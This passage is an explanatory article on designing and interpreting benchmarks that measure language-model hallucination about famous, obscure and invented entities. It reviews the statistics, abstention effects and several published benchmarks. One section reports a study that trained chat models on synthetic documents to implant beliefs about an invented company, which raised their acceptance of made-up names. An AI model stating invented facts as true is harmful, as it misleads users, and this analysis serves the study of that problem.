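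A designer can also leave out moderately familiar entities. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) ranks entities by a weighted sum of page views, references and article length, and keeps only the top and bottom 10%. This makes a difference between the groups easier to detect, but that difference will be larger than between adjacent groups, and the benchmark doesn't test the entities in between.

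### Matching the questions and checking the answers

The groups should contain the same kinds of question in the same proportions. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions about birth dates wrong and 20% of questions about playing positions wrong, however famous the player is. If dates make up 20% of the famous group's questions and 80% of the obscure group's, the model's error rate will be 26% on the famous group and 44% on the obscure group. The difference in question types would explain the whole 18-point gap. *Head-to-Tail* avoids this problem by using each question template equally often in its head, torso and tail groups.

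The correct answers should also be comparable between the two groups. If most of the famous players come from capital cities and most of the obscure ones from villages, a model that guesses capitals will seem to know more about the famous players. Each famous player should therefore be matched with an obscure one from the same country whose birthplace is of similar size.

Matching has a drawback, because databases often lack facts about obscure entities. If the designer keeps only lower-league players whose birthplace is listed in Wikidata, the group will be better documented than lower-league players in general. Maharjan and Liu needed 173 obscure technology entities to produce about as many questions as 39 famous ones. They also built a smaller set with equal numbers of entities in both groups, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the full set.

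A person or a program then writes the questions, and someone has to check the reference answers. A second source can reveal wrong answers and questions with more than one right answer. The checks need to be equally strict for the famous and obscure groups, since removing bad questions from the famous group alone would lower its error rate but not the obscure group's.

### How many questions each group needs

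For an error rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when the error rate is 50%. The table gives the margin at that rate in percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two groups of the same size.

| Questions per group | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 |
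| 400 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions per group, a difference between error rates of 45% and 55% could easily be due to chance, but with 400 it would be statistically significant.

When an error rate covers only attempted questions, n is the number of attempts. If a model declines 57% of 400 questions, only 172 answers remain, and the margin of error grows from 4.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Since models tend to abstain more on obscure entities, the obscure group may need more questions than the famous one.

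The formula works badly for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in groups of famous entities. If a model gets 2 of 50 questions wrong, the formula gives 4% plus or minus 5.4 points, so the interval extends below zero. The Wilson score interval for the same result is 1.1% to 13.5%. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) used Wilson intervals for rates of fabricated sources.

Several questions about one player also provide less information than the same number about different players. A model that knows one fact about him is more likely to know the others. If there are m questions per player and their results have a correlation of r, the number of independent questions they are worth is:

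effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, 400 questions spread over 100 players, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same player, give about the same precision as 211 independent questions. The margin of error is then 6.8 percentage points instead of 4.9.

### Early benchmarks with famous and obscure entities

PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues released in 2022, contains questions built from Wikidata facts and lists the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Users choose their own page-view cutoffs to separate famous entities from obscure ones. A model's overall score on PopQA mainly reflects its accuracy on rare facts.

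*Head-to-Tail* later used fixed groups of entities and about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics. It told models to answer "unsure" if they were not confident. The table shows the results for two of its 14 models as percentages. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
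| ChatGPT, head | 29.4 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 36.9 |
| ChatGPT, torso | 21.9 | 14.6 | 63.5 | 40.0 |
| ChatGPT, tail | 9.5 | 10.5 | 80.0 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-33B, head | 26.0 | 72.8 | 1.2 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA-33B, torso | 19.8 | 78.7 | 1.5 | 79.9 |
| LLaMA-33B, tail | 8.8 | 88.6 | 2.6 | 91.0 |

ChatGPT gave wrong answers to a smaller share of tail questions than head questions because it declined four-fifths of the tail questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often about tail entities. LLaMA-33B rarely declined, so its error rate rose from head to tail both across all questions and across only those it answered. Whether a benchmark finds a higher error rate for tail entities can therefore depend on whether it counts declined questions in the total.

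The cut points also affected the results. ChatGPT correctly answered 51% of the questions about head films, 46% about torso films and 6% about tail films. The small difference between head and torso is less surprising given how popular the torso films are.

*Head-to-Tail* also sorted its general questions by how common the relation was. Accuracy did not differ consistently between common and rare relations across models. One explanation in the paper is that databases record rare relations mostly for famous entities, and models answer questions about those entities more accurately.

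FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, tests longer answers. Models write biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles and whose fame varies widely. A program splits each biography into single claims, retrieves relevant passages and checks whether they support each claim.

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) applied this method to entities that people ask chatbots about. They took names from a million conversations, removed ambiguous ones and collected up to ten web pages about each. Of the 7,917 entities that remained, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

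The researchers compared entities with and without Wikipedia pages. They also sorted the names by the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to them. Llama-3-8B was one of the 15 models tested, so the sorting is less independent for that model. All eight models in the Wikipedia comparison did worse on entities without pages, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. Models without web search also did worse on rarer names. Both comparisons used the share of entities for which every claim was correct and counted abstentions as failures, so some of the decline may come from models declining to answer rather than making things up.

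Zhao and colleagues also showed that abstention can change a ranking. Web pages supported 93.4% of Claude 3 Haiku's claims and 92.3% of GPT-4o's, but Haiku declined to describe about a quarter of the entities. On the 5,891 entities that all five leading models described, web pages supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims and 93.7% of Haiku's.

### Ten groups based on Wikipedia links

PreciseWikiQA, one of the HalluLens tasks by Bang and colleagues, sorts Wikipedia articles by harmonic centrality. This measures how few links a reader would have to follow to reach an article from the others:

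H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from article y to article x, and the sum covers all other articles. An article that links directly to x adds 1, one that is two links away adds ½, and one with no path to x adds nothing.

Bang and colleagues divided 44,754 good-quality articles into ten groups by centrality and randomly chose 500 from each. For every article, a language model wrote a question based on a random section, then in a separate step wrote a reference answer from the same section. They discarded questions that could not be answered from the section and answers longer than ten words. In a sample, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct. The model that graded the replies judged correctness accurately 95.6% of the time.

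The table shows the overall results for two models as percentages.

| | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 57 | 4 |
| Wrong, of attempted | 27 | 45 |
| Wrong, of all | 12 | 43 |
| Correct, of all | 32 | 53 |

Llama-3.1-405B was more reliable when it answered, but GPT-4o gave many more correct answers. Meta and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so these results mainly show how the design works.

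A benchmark should also report abstentions for each group, because error rates alone can miss the effect of familiarity. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate over attempted questions stayed about the same across the ten groups, but the model refused more often in the hardest group and gave more correct answers as the questions got easier. GPT-4o seldom refused, and it hallucinated more about the least connected articles.

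Dividing the questions into ten groups also leaves fairly few answers in each. In one run, Llama-3.1-405B would have answered an average of about 216 questions per group, so its error rate for each group would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Differences between neighbouring groups would often be smaller than this margin.

Bang and colleagues used only the five easier groups for LongWiki, a companion task with paragraph-length answers, because too many refusals would have made hallucination hard to measure. LongWiki scores therefore don't cover the entities for which familiarity matters most.

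### A difficulty estimate instead of groups

KGHaluBench, by Robertson and colleagues, adjusts accuracy for estimated difficulty, so it doesn't need cut points between famous and obscure entities. It estimates popularity from seven statistics: page views from 2017 to 2025, article length, and the numbers of links from other entities, neighbours in Wikidata, identifiers in outside databases, statements, and references for those statements.

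To weight the seven statistics, the researchers gave 34 models 1,500 questions each, which produced 51,000 results. They used 70% of these to train a predictor of how well the models knew an entity, with the logarithms of the statistics as inputs. An automated search tried combinations of standard machine-learning methods, and the researchers took the weights from the resulting predictor. On the other 30% of the results, the estimated difficulty of a question had a moderate rank correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores on it.

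Difficulty enters the final score through this formula:

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this test / average difficulty of all tests)

If a model scores 45% on a test with a difficulty of 0.55, and the average difficulty is 0.50, its weighted accuracy is 49.5%. The main experiment gave 25 models ten tests of 150 questions each. Weighting reduced the standard deviation of a model's scores across its tests only slightly, from an average of 2.57 points to 2.45, and barely changed mean accuracy.

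The difficulty of a question can also depend on the model's reply. If the model describes the wrong entity, the formula replaces the complexity of the three requested facts with a typical value for that type of entity, so two models can get different difficulty values for the same question.

GPT-5 had the highest weighted accuracy, 65.6%, followed by Grok 4 (63.7%) and GPT-4.1 (63.6%). Robertson and colleagues did not publish unweighted accuracy for each model, so it is unclear whether the weighting changed the ranking. Any changes were probably small, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out over ten tests.

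The choice of measure changes the ranking much more. When it didn't abstain, GPT-5 mini described the wrong entity in about 8% of its replies, the lowest rate of any model, but it ranked 11th by weighted accuracy after abstaining on half of the questions. Weighted accuracy gives a model one point for each correct fact, up to three per question, and one point for abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would therefore score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models tested.

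Larger models usually identified the right entity but still got many details wrong or omitted them. The share of attempts that described the wrong entity fell from 55% for the smallest models to 12% for the large commercial ones. Among replies about the right entity, the share of requested facts that were wrong or missing fell only from about 52% to 27%. Like the weighted accuracy, these figures combine famous and obscure entities.

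### Obscure groups that leave out the most obscure

All the designs that take their entities from Wikipedia leave out the most obscure ones, such as a lower-league footballer with two lines in a local newspaper. The articles in PreciseWikiQA make up less than 1% of English Wikipedia, and even the least connected of them meets a quality standard. ShadowBench requires at least 15 sentences of text and a summary box. KGHaluBench discards any entity that lacks one of its seven statistics.

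The entities in a "tail" made up of such articles probably appeared in most models' training data. The WikiProfile results suggest that many errors on such a group will be failures of recall, which don't show how a model behaves when the answer was not in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues extended the range by including entities without Wikipedia pages, but they still had to remove those with no usable web pages. Entities without a Wikipedia page aren't always obscure, because popular software or a new product may not have one. A benchmark designer could put entities without Wikipedia pages in a separate group and sort them by search hits or by how often they appear in text.

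### Less reliable marking for obscure entities

Claims about more obscure entities are harder to check. Zhao and colleagues took 50 entities and manually reviewed the claims about them that their program had marked as unsupported. Depending on the model, 19% to 27% of these claims were not mistakes. Sometimes the program had retrieved passages that lacked the relevant information, and sometimes it had misjudged the passages. The researchers did not break these figures down by rarity, but retrieving passages that lack the relevant information is probably a worse problem for entities with few sources.

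If marking errors are more common in the obscure group, they exaggerate the effect of familiarity. Let e be the true error rate and f the share of correct replies that the grader marks as wrong. If the grader catches every real error, the measured rate is:

measured rate = e + (1 − e)f

If a model's true error rates are 20% for famous players and 30% for obscure ones, and f is 5% and 20% respectively, the measured rates are 24% and 44%, so the true gap of 10 points is measured as 20.

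Checking a random sample of the replies marked wrong in each group would reveal this. In the example, about 17% of the replies marked wrong for famous players and 32% of those for obscure players would be correct. Reducing each group's measured rate by its share recovers the true rate. A single check across both groups would give one average correction and leave most of the exaggeration in place.

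### Leaked questions and ageing groups

Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers may include them in training text, deliberately or not. Other researchers also spread the questions by reusing them, as Qiu and colleagues did when they altered PopQA answers to make examples of hallucination. Leaked questions probably help models more with obscure entities. One more statement of a birthplace adds little if the training text already contains 10,000, but it may matter if the text contains only five. The gap between famous and obscure entities could then shrink just because the model had learned the test questions.

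PreciseWikiQA reduces this risk by generating new questions for every run. Its results were stable, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. The new questions may still cover facts that earlier versions made public, but a model cannot succeed by memorising a fixed list. The alternative is to keep the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with most of AA-Omniscience.

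The groups also go out of date. A lower-league player, for example, can move to a major club and become famous within a season. *Head-to-Tail* excluded most entities that were too new to have reliable popularity figures, with cut-off years of 2015 for books and 2020 for films and academic work. This makes the sorting more stable, but each year the list becomes less representative of what people ask about.

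A short burst of attention can put an entity in the wrong group from the start. If an article gets 1.2 million views in one month and 500 in each of the other 11, its monthly average is about 100,500. Under the cuts at 1,000 and 100,000, that average would put it in the most popular group, even though its median of 500 falls in the least popular one. *When the Text Is Silent* therefore also sorts people by whether attention to them was sustained, intermittent or concentrated in a single month.

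A group can become uninformative as models improve, even if the entities' fame doesn't change. In the ShadowBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered more than 98% of multiple-choice questions about famous entities when the questions named them. It got about 78% right for obscure actors. Scores on the famous group can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models, so most of the useful differences will be in the obscure group. Replacing the easy questions makes the test useful again but prevents comparison with earlier results, unless each group keeps some of the old questions.

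## Invented entities as the unknown group

Most models were probably trained on even the least popular Wikipedia articles, so a wrong answer about an obscure entity may be a failure to recall a stored fact. Invented entities rule this out because no text can contain facts about them, so any detail the model supplies is fabricated. The tester doesn't need reference answers and only has to check whether the model treated the entity as real or declined to answer. In the earlier formula, k is 0, so the error rate depends only on what the model does when it lacks an answer.

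### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench by recombining parts of real names. For general terms, a program splits real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" produce "entermolecule". It then replaces half of the words in a real term with invented ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

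To invent an entity, the program finds a phrase that recurs in many names of the same kind, such as "Battle for" among historical events. It then adds a rarer word from the same kind of name, such as "Wagner", to make "Battle for Wagner". Other invented names include "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". The researchers left out names of people to protect privacy.

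They then searched for each name in a version of Dolma with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four patterns of capitalisation, and discarded every name they found, which left 62,411. The paper's table lists 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities, which add up to that total, but its text gives 25,890 entities. One collection of medical terms supplied 45% of the names, but the overall scores give equal weight to each of the 17 sources.

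Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not. On 120 sampled replies, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. It was also one of the tested models, so some of the replies it classified were its own.

Scoring replies only by whether the model abstained misses some errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of the 64 (17%) contained false information. A model can correctly say that it knows of no "Delta Air train crash" and then describe another accident that never happened. Finding such errors requires the ordinary fact-checking that invented names were supposed to make unnecessary.

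### Questions that presuppose existence

The question "Where was X discovered?" presupposes that X exists, while "Does the term X actually exist?" does not. Jung and Gonen asked about each name's existence, meaning, date and place, and the table gives some of the false acceptance rates as percentages. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that reasons before answering, used here at its low effort setting.

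| Model and type of name | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, terms | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, entities | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B, terms | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 12B, entities | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, entities | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, terms | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entities | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

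GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but 73% when asked where they came from. It therefore accepted at least 69% of the terms only when asked about their origin. A benchmark that asked only about existence would make this model look very reliable.

Presupposition doesn't explain every difference. Llama 3.1 8B accepted terms more often when asked whether they existed (14%) than when asked when they first appeared (1%). How the replies were marked may partly explain this. In a finer classification of the replies, Jung and Gonen count a reply as an abstention if it doesn't give the requested detail, even if it assumes the thing exists. A reply that a term "has no specific date of origin" could therefore count as an abstention.

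The questions also differ in form. A model that tends to answer "no" will do well on yes-or-no questions about invented names, whether or not it can tell them from real ones. A cleaner test of presupposition would keep the requested detail the same and change only whether the question assumes that the entity exists, for example by comparing "Where was X discovered?" with "Where was X discovered, if it exists?".

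The meaning question has a different problem, because a reader can often work out a sensible meaning for an invented term. For example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can reasonably interpret the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug. The judge accepts such a reply only if the model makes clear that it is guessing, so some of the false acceptances on meaning are less serious than an invented date or place.

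### Mixed and generated names in HalluLens

NonExistentRefusal, a task in HalluLens, uses names invented in two other ways. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 mixed names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing, for example, the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models generate 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Models often identified their own generated names as fake. To reduce this bias, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles.

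The prompts, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica", presuppose that the entity exists. The table shows the percentage false acceptance rates for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | All mixed names | Generated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 68 | 82 | 91 | 66 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 | 62 | 76 | 94 | 60 | 13 |
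| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 78 | 76 | 90 | 61 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 93 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 78 |

All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones, averaging 58% and 24%. The paper's discussion describes generated names as the harder kind, but its tables contradict this. One possible reason for the gap is that a mixed species name may keep a real genus (its first word) that the model has learned something about. A model may also have learned that it cannot have information on every bookshop in Hong Kong.

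The Gemma models refuse to give any information about medicines, real or not, so Gemma's 0% for medicines doesn't show that it can recognise invented drugs. Without the medicines category, Gemma 2 27B's rate for mixed names would be 81% instead of 61%.

Bang and colleagues also tested whether the location of an invented business or event matters, by sorting cities and countries by how often books mention them. They report in one passage that the false acceptance rate was lowest for places of middling frequency, but in the appendix that it was highest for those places. Their explanation fits only the appendix. They suggest that a model has enough information about famous places to detect that a business doesn't exist, and can detect that it has little information about obscure ones, but is uncertain about those in between.

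### Model size and reasoning

Larger models do not consistently reject more invented names. In the Qwen 3 family, the average false acceptance rate over both types of name and all four PhantomBench questions fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. For Llama, it was 8% at 8 billion parameters and 22% at 70 billion. HalluLens reports a similar rise for Llama 3.1, from 13% to 24%, but only 7% for the 405-billion-parameter version.

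Differences in training may matter more than size. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41% of the invented names in HalluLens, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. Specialised training has mixed effects. Jung and Gonen found that a medical version of Gemma accepted fewer invented medical terms than the general model (47% against 90%), but a medical version of Mistral accepted more (76% against 67%). A legal version of Mistral accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

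Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models accept more invented names than other models do. But the models they compared also differ in many other ways, and Gemma 3 12B, which is not one of their reasoning models, had the highest acceptance rates in their main comparison.

They also report that GPT-OSS-20B accepted fewer names at medium than at low reasoning effort. This is hard to judge because, at medium effort, the model often ran out of tokens before answering. It finished only 25% of its replies about the places of terms, and accepted the term in 44% of those. If it had finished every reply, the rate could have been from 11% to 86%. The evidence is better for questions about the meaning of terms, where it finished 80% of its replies. Even if it had accepted the term in every unfinished reply, the rate would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort.

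None of the models in these two benchmarks is more recent than 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

A model can get a low false acceptance rate by refusing most questions. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common things, which each occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more often on invented names than on common ones, so they were not refusing indiscriminately. However, the models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common ones, so their low false acceptance rates come partly from refusing more questions in general.

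The comparison also included rare entities, defined as those with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Reliable answers about rare entities are hard to collect, so it would help testers if invented names could replace them. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four questions and two types of name, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare names and 0.322 with those on common names. Jung and Gonen take this as evidence that invented names can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

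Some of the 0.755 could come from the general readiness to refuse, since a cautious model will abstain often on both groups. One way to check is to calculate the partial correlation, which controls for abstention on common names:

partial correlation = (r_IR − r_IC × r_RC) / √((1 − r_IC²)(1 − r_RC²))

The correlation is 0.755 between invented and rare names (r_IR) and 0.322 between invented and common names (r_IC). The paper doesn't give the correlation between rare and common names (r_RC), but whatever that value is, the partial correlation between invented and rare names, controlling for common names, is at least 0.72. Readiness to refuse, measured this way, explains very little of the correlation between invented and rare names.

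Abstention on common names may be a poor measure of caution, though. When models abstained on common names, they were more likely to assume the thing existed and say the question didn't apply to it. On rare and invented names, most models abstained in a different mix of ways, including saying they didn't know, suggesting a similar name or asking for context. A model could be very cautious about unfamiliar names and still answer nearly every question about common ones.

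Across the 13 models in HalluLens, the share of invented names that a model rejected correlates at 0.70 with its false refusal rate on PreciseWikiQA, whose questions all concern real things. That is almost as high as the 0.755 correlation, although many of those questions are about well-known subjects. A tendency to abstain whenever an answer is missing would produce both correlations. Invented names would then help predict which models abstain most on rare names, but this wouldn't show that a model finds the two kinds of name equally unfamiliar.

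The wording of the questions could also raise the correlation. If all models abstain more when asked for a date than for a meaning, the rates for rare and invented names will rise and fall together. A stricter test would subtract each model's average and each question's average before calculating the correlation.

Abstention rates on invented and rare names can also differ even when they are highly correlated across models. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 60% and 30% of invented names and on 45%, 30% and 15% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, but every model abstains half as often on rare names. Jung and Gonen did not publish the rates for rare names, so their results support using invented names to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model will abstain on a rare subject.

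Some evidence suggests that models treat obscure and invented entities differently, since internal activity in the Bielik models partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones. Invented names also cannot test whether a model fails to recall a fact it has stored.

### Existence and familiarity

Comparing famous real people with invented ones varies both whether the person exists and how often the person appears in training text. Separating existence from familiarity requires four cases: real and familiar, real and unfamiliar, invented and familiar, and invented and unfamiliar.

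| Subject | Exists | In the training text | Good reply to "Who is X?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lewandowski | Yes | Very often | A correct description |
| A lower-league player | Yes | Rarely or never | What the model has learned, or "I don't know" |
| Sherlock Holmes | No | Very often | "A fictional detective" |
| Roman Lewandowicz | No | Never | "I don't know of anyone by that name" |

A model that has read nothing about the lower-league player can only guess from the names whether either he or Lewandowicz is real. The answer "That person does not exist" would be correct for Lewandowicz, who is invented, but false for the player, who is real.

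PhantomBench doesn't penalise a model that denies the existence of everything unfamiliar, because its judge gives credit for any reply that doesn't accept the name. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, classify sampled replies more strictly. They count "Not a widely recognized entity" as unknown rather than fictional, because it describes "obscurity, not non-existence". A benchmark that separated "unknown" replies from "fictional" ones could measure how often a model wrongly denies that obscure real things exist.

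Nutter and colleagues tested 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up entities, including people, companies and places. They gave each model the beginning of an answer, as in "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. To calculate the score, they corrected both probabilities for length, divided the probability of "real" by their sum, and averaged the result over seven wordings and several system prompts.

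The study was mainly about the effects of training a finished chat model on synthetic documents to give it new beliefs. The documents presented an invented company and its AI assistant as real. The table shows the average scores, as percentages, for 40 entities of each kind before and after this training.

| Model | Real | Fictional | Made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 91.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
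| Qwen3-14B, after | 91.5 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before | 92.3 | 8.4 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, after | 92.8 | 44.8 | 71.3 |

Before the training, both models scored Harry Potter and Narnia as unreal, although both names appear often in their pretraining data. So familiarity alone doesn't make a model treat something as existing. Llama gave made-up names a higher score than famous fictional ones, probably because its pretraining data often described Narnia as fictional and contained nothing about the made-up names.

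After the training, the models' scores for made-up names rose sharply, although the documents had nothing to do with those names. The models had become much more likely to treat the names as real, which shows that a false acceptance rate can change considerably without any change in familiarity. The effect was much smaller when Nutter and colleagues trained each model's earlier, pretrained version and then added the resulting changes to the chat model. The scores for made-up names were then 22.8% for Qwen and 27.5% for Llama.

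The figures before training separate real from made-up entities more sharply than an unselected sample would, because the researchers dropped five entities that Llama had placed on the wrong side of 50%, four of them made-up. They also kept only wordings that separated the two groups by more than 50 points, rejecting "Is X something that actually exists?", which had a gap of 13 points. These choices make sense for tracking changes within a model, but a benchmark that discarded the names a model got wrong would underestimate its false acceptance rate.

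Asking only whether something is real groups Sherlock Holmes with the invented name Roman Lewandowicz. To separate them, a tester can also ask whether the name exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend", a phrase from one of the statements Nutter and colleagues used to examine the models' internal activity. Fictional names also need checking. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, for example, took words from invented languages such as Dothraki and Na'vi and excluded any that also occur in a real language.

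An unfamiliar name doesn't always call for abstention, because the user may have supplied the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Nine models then answered questions from the altered text. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine did significantly worse than on the original text. Unfamiliarity can therefore lower accuracy even when the model has all the information it needs, although the new dates and numbers may account for some of the drop.

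### Checking that a name has no referent

No search can prove that something doesn't exist. An exact search of Dolma misses entities whose names are spelled differently and entities that appeared after the corpus's 2023 cut-off. It can also miss rare entities by chance. If writers mention a small local festival once per trillion tokens on average, the chance of finding no mention in 2.3 trillion tokens is about 10%.

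A few invented names that turn out to be real have little effect on the overall score. If 1% of the names are real, the false acceptance rate can be wrong by at most one percentage point. The error can be larger when the method of making names often produces real ones. Bang and colleagues checked their mixed species names only against ITIS, the database that supplied the words. ITIS holds about 145,000 records, but biologists have described more than a million species, so some of the mixed names may belong to real species missing from the database. If a model described one of these species correctly, the benchmark would count the reply as a hallucination.

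Personal names are especially hard to verify as invented because most people leave few public traces. Somebody may well be called Roman Lewandowicz, and the tester can only establish that no athlete of that name is on record. The question should therefore say that it is about an athlete.

Strict checks can also leave names that look unnatural. A short, natural name is more likely to occur somewhere in Dolma and be removed by the filter, while awkward ones such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" remain. A model might reject these because of their wording. Jung and Gonen had two people rate generated and rare real names on a five-point scale. The generated entities scored significantly lower than real ones for specificity (2.6 versus 3.6). Plausibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the test was too small to show that the generated names look as natural as real ones.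 It included only 10 rare terms and 12 rare entities, and the raters hardly agreed about the plausibility of terms.

A web search is a useful second check because it covers recent events and small businesses. Bang and colleagues used one to check their generated names, and Tighidet and colleagues combined web and Wikipedia searches with human review. Human review takes longer, but it can catch a real entity with a slightly different name, which an exact search would miss.

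The tested model may also be able to search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because it returns no matches, but they did not measure this effect. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, and the model can still misdescribe the term. Results from a model with search are therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles unfamiliar names without search, for example in a hospital that bars outside searches for privacy reasons.

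Invented names can leak into training text, as any test question can, and once they are online, a search will find pages that describe them as invented. PhantomBench and HalluLens both let testers generate new names, but each new set must be checked again and may be easier or harder for models to reject.
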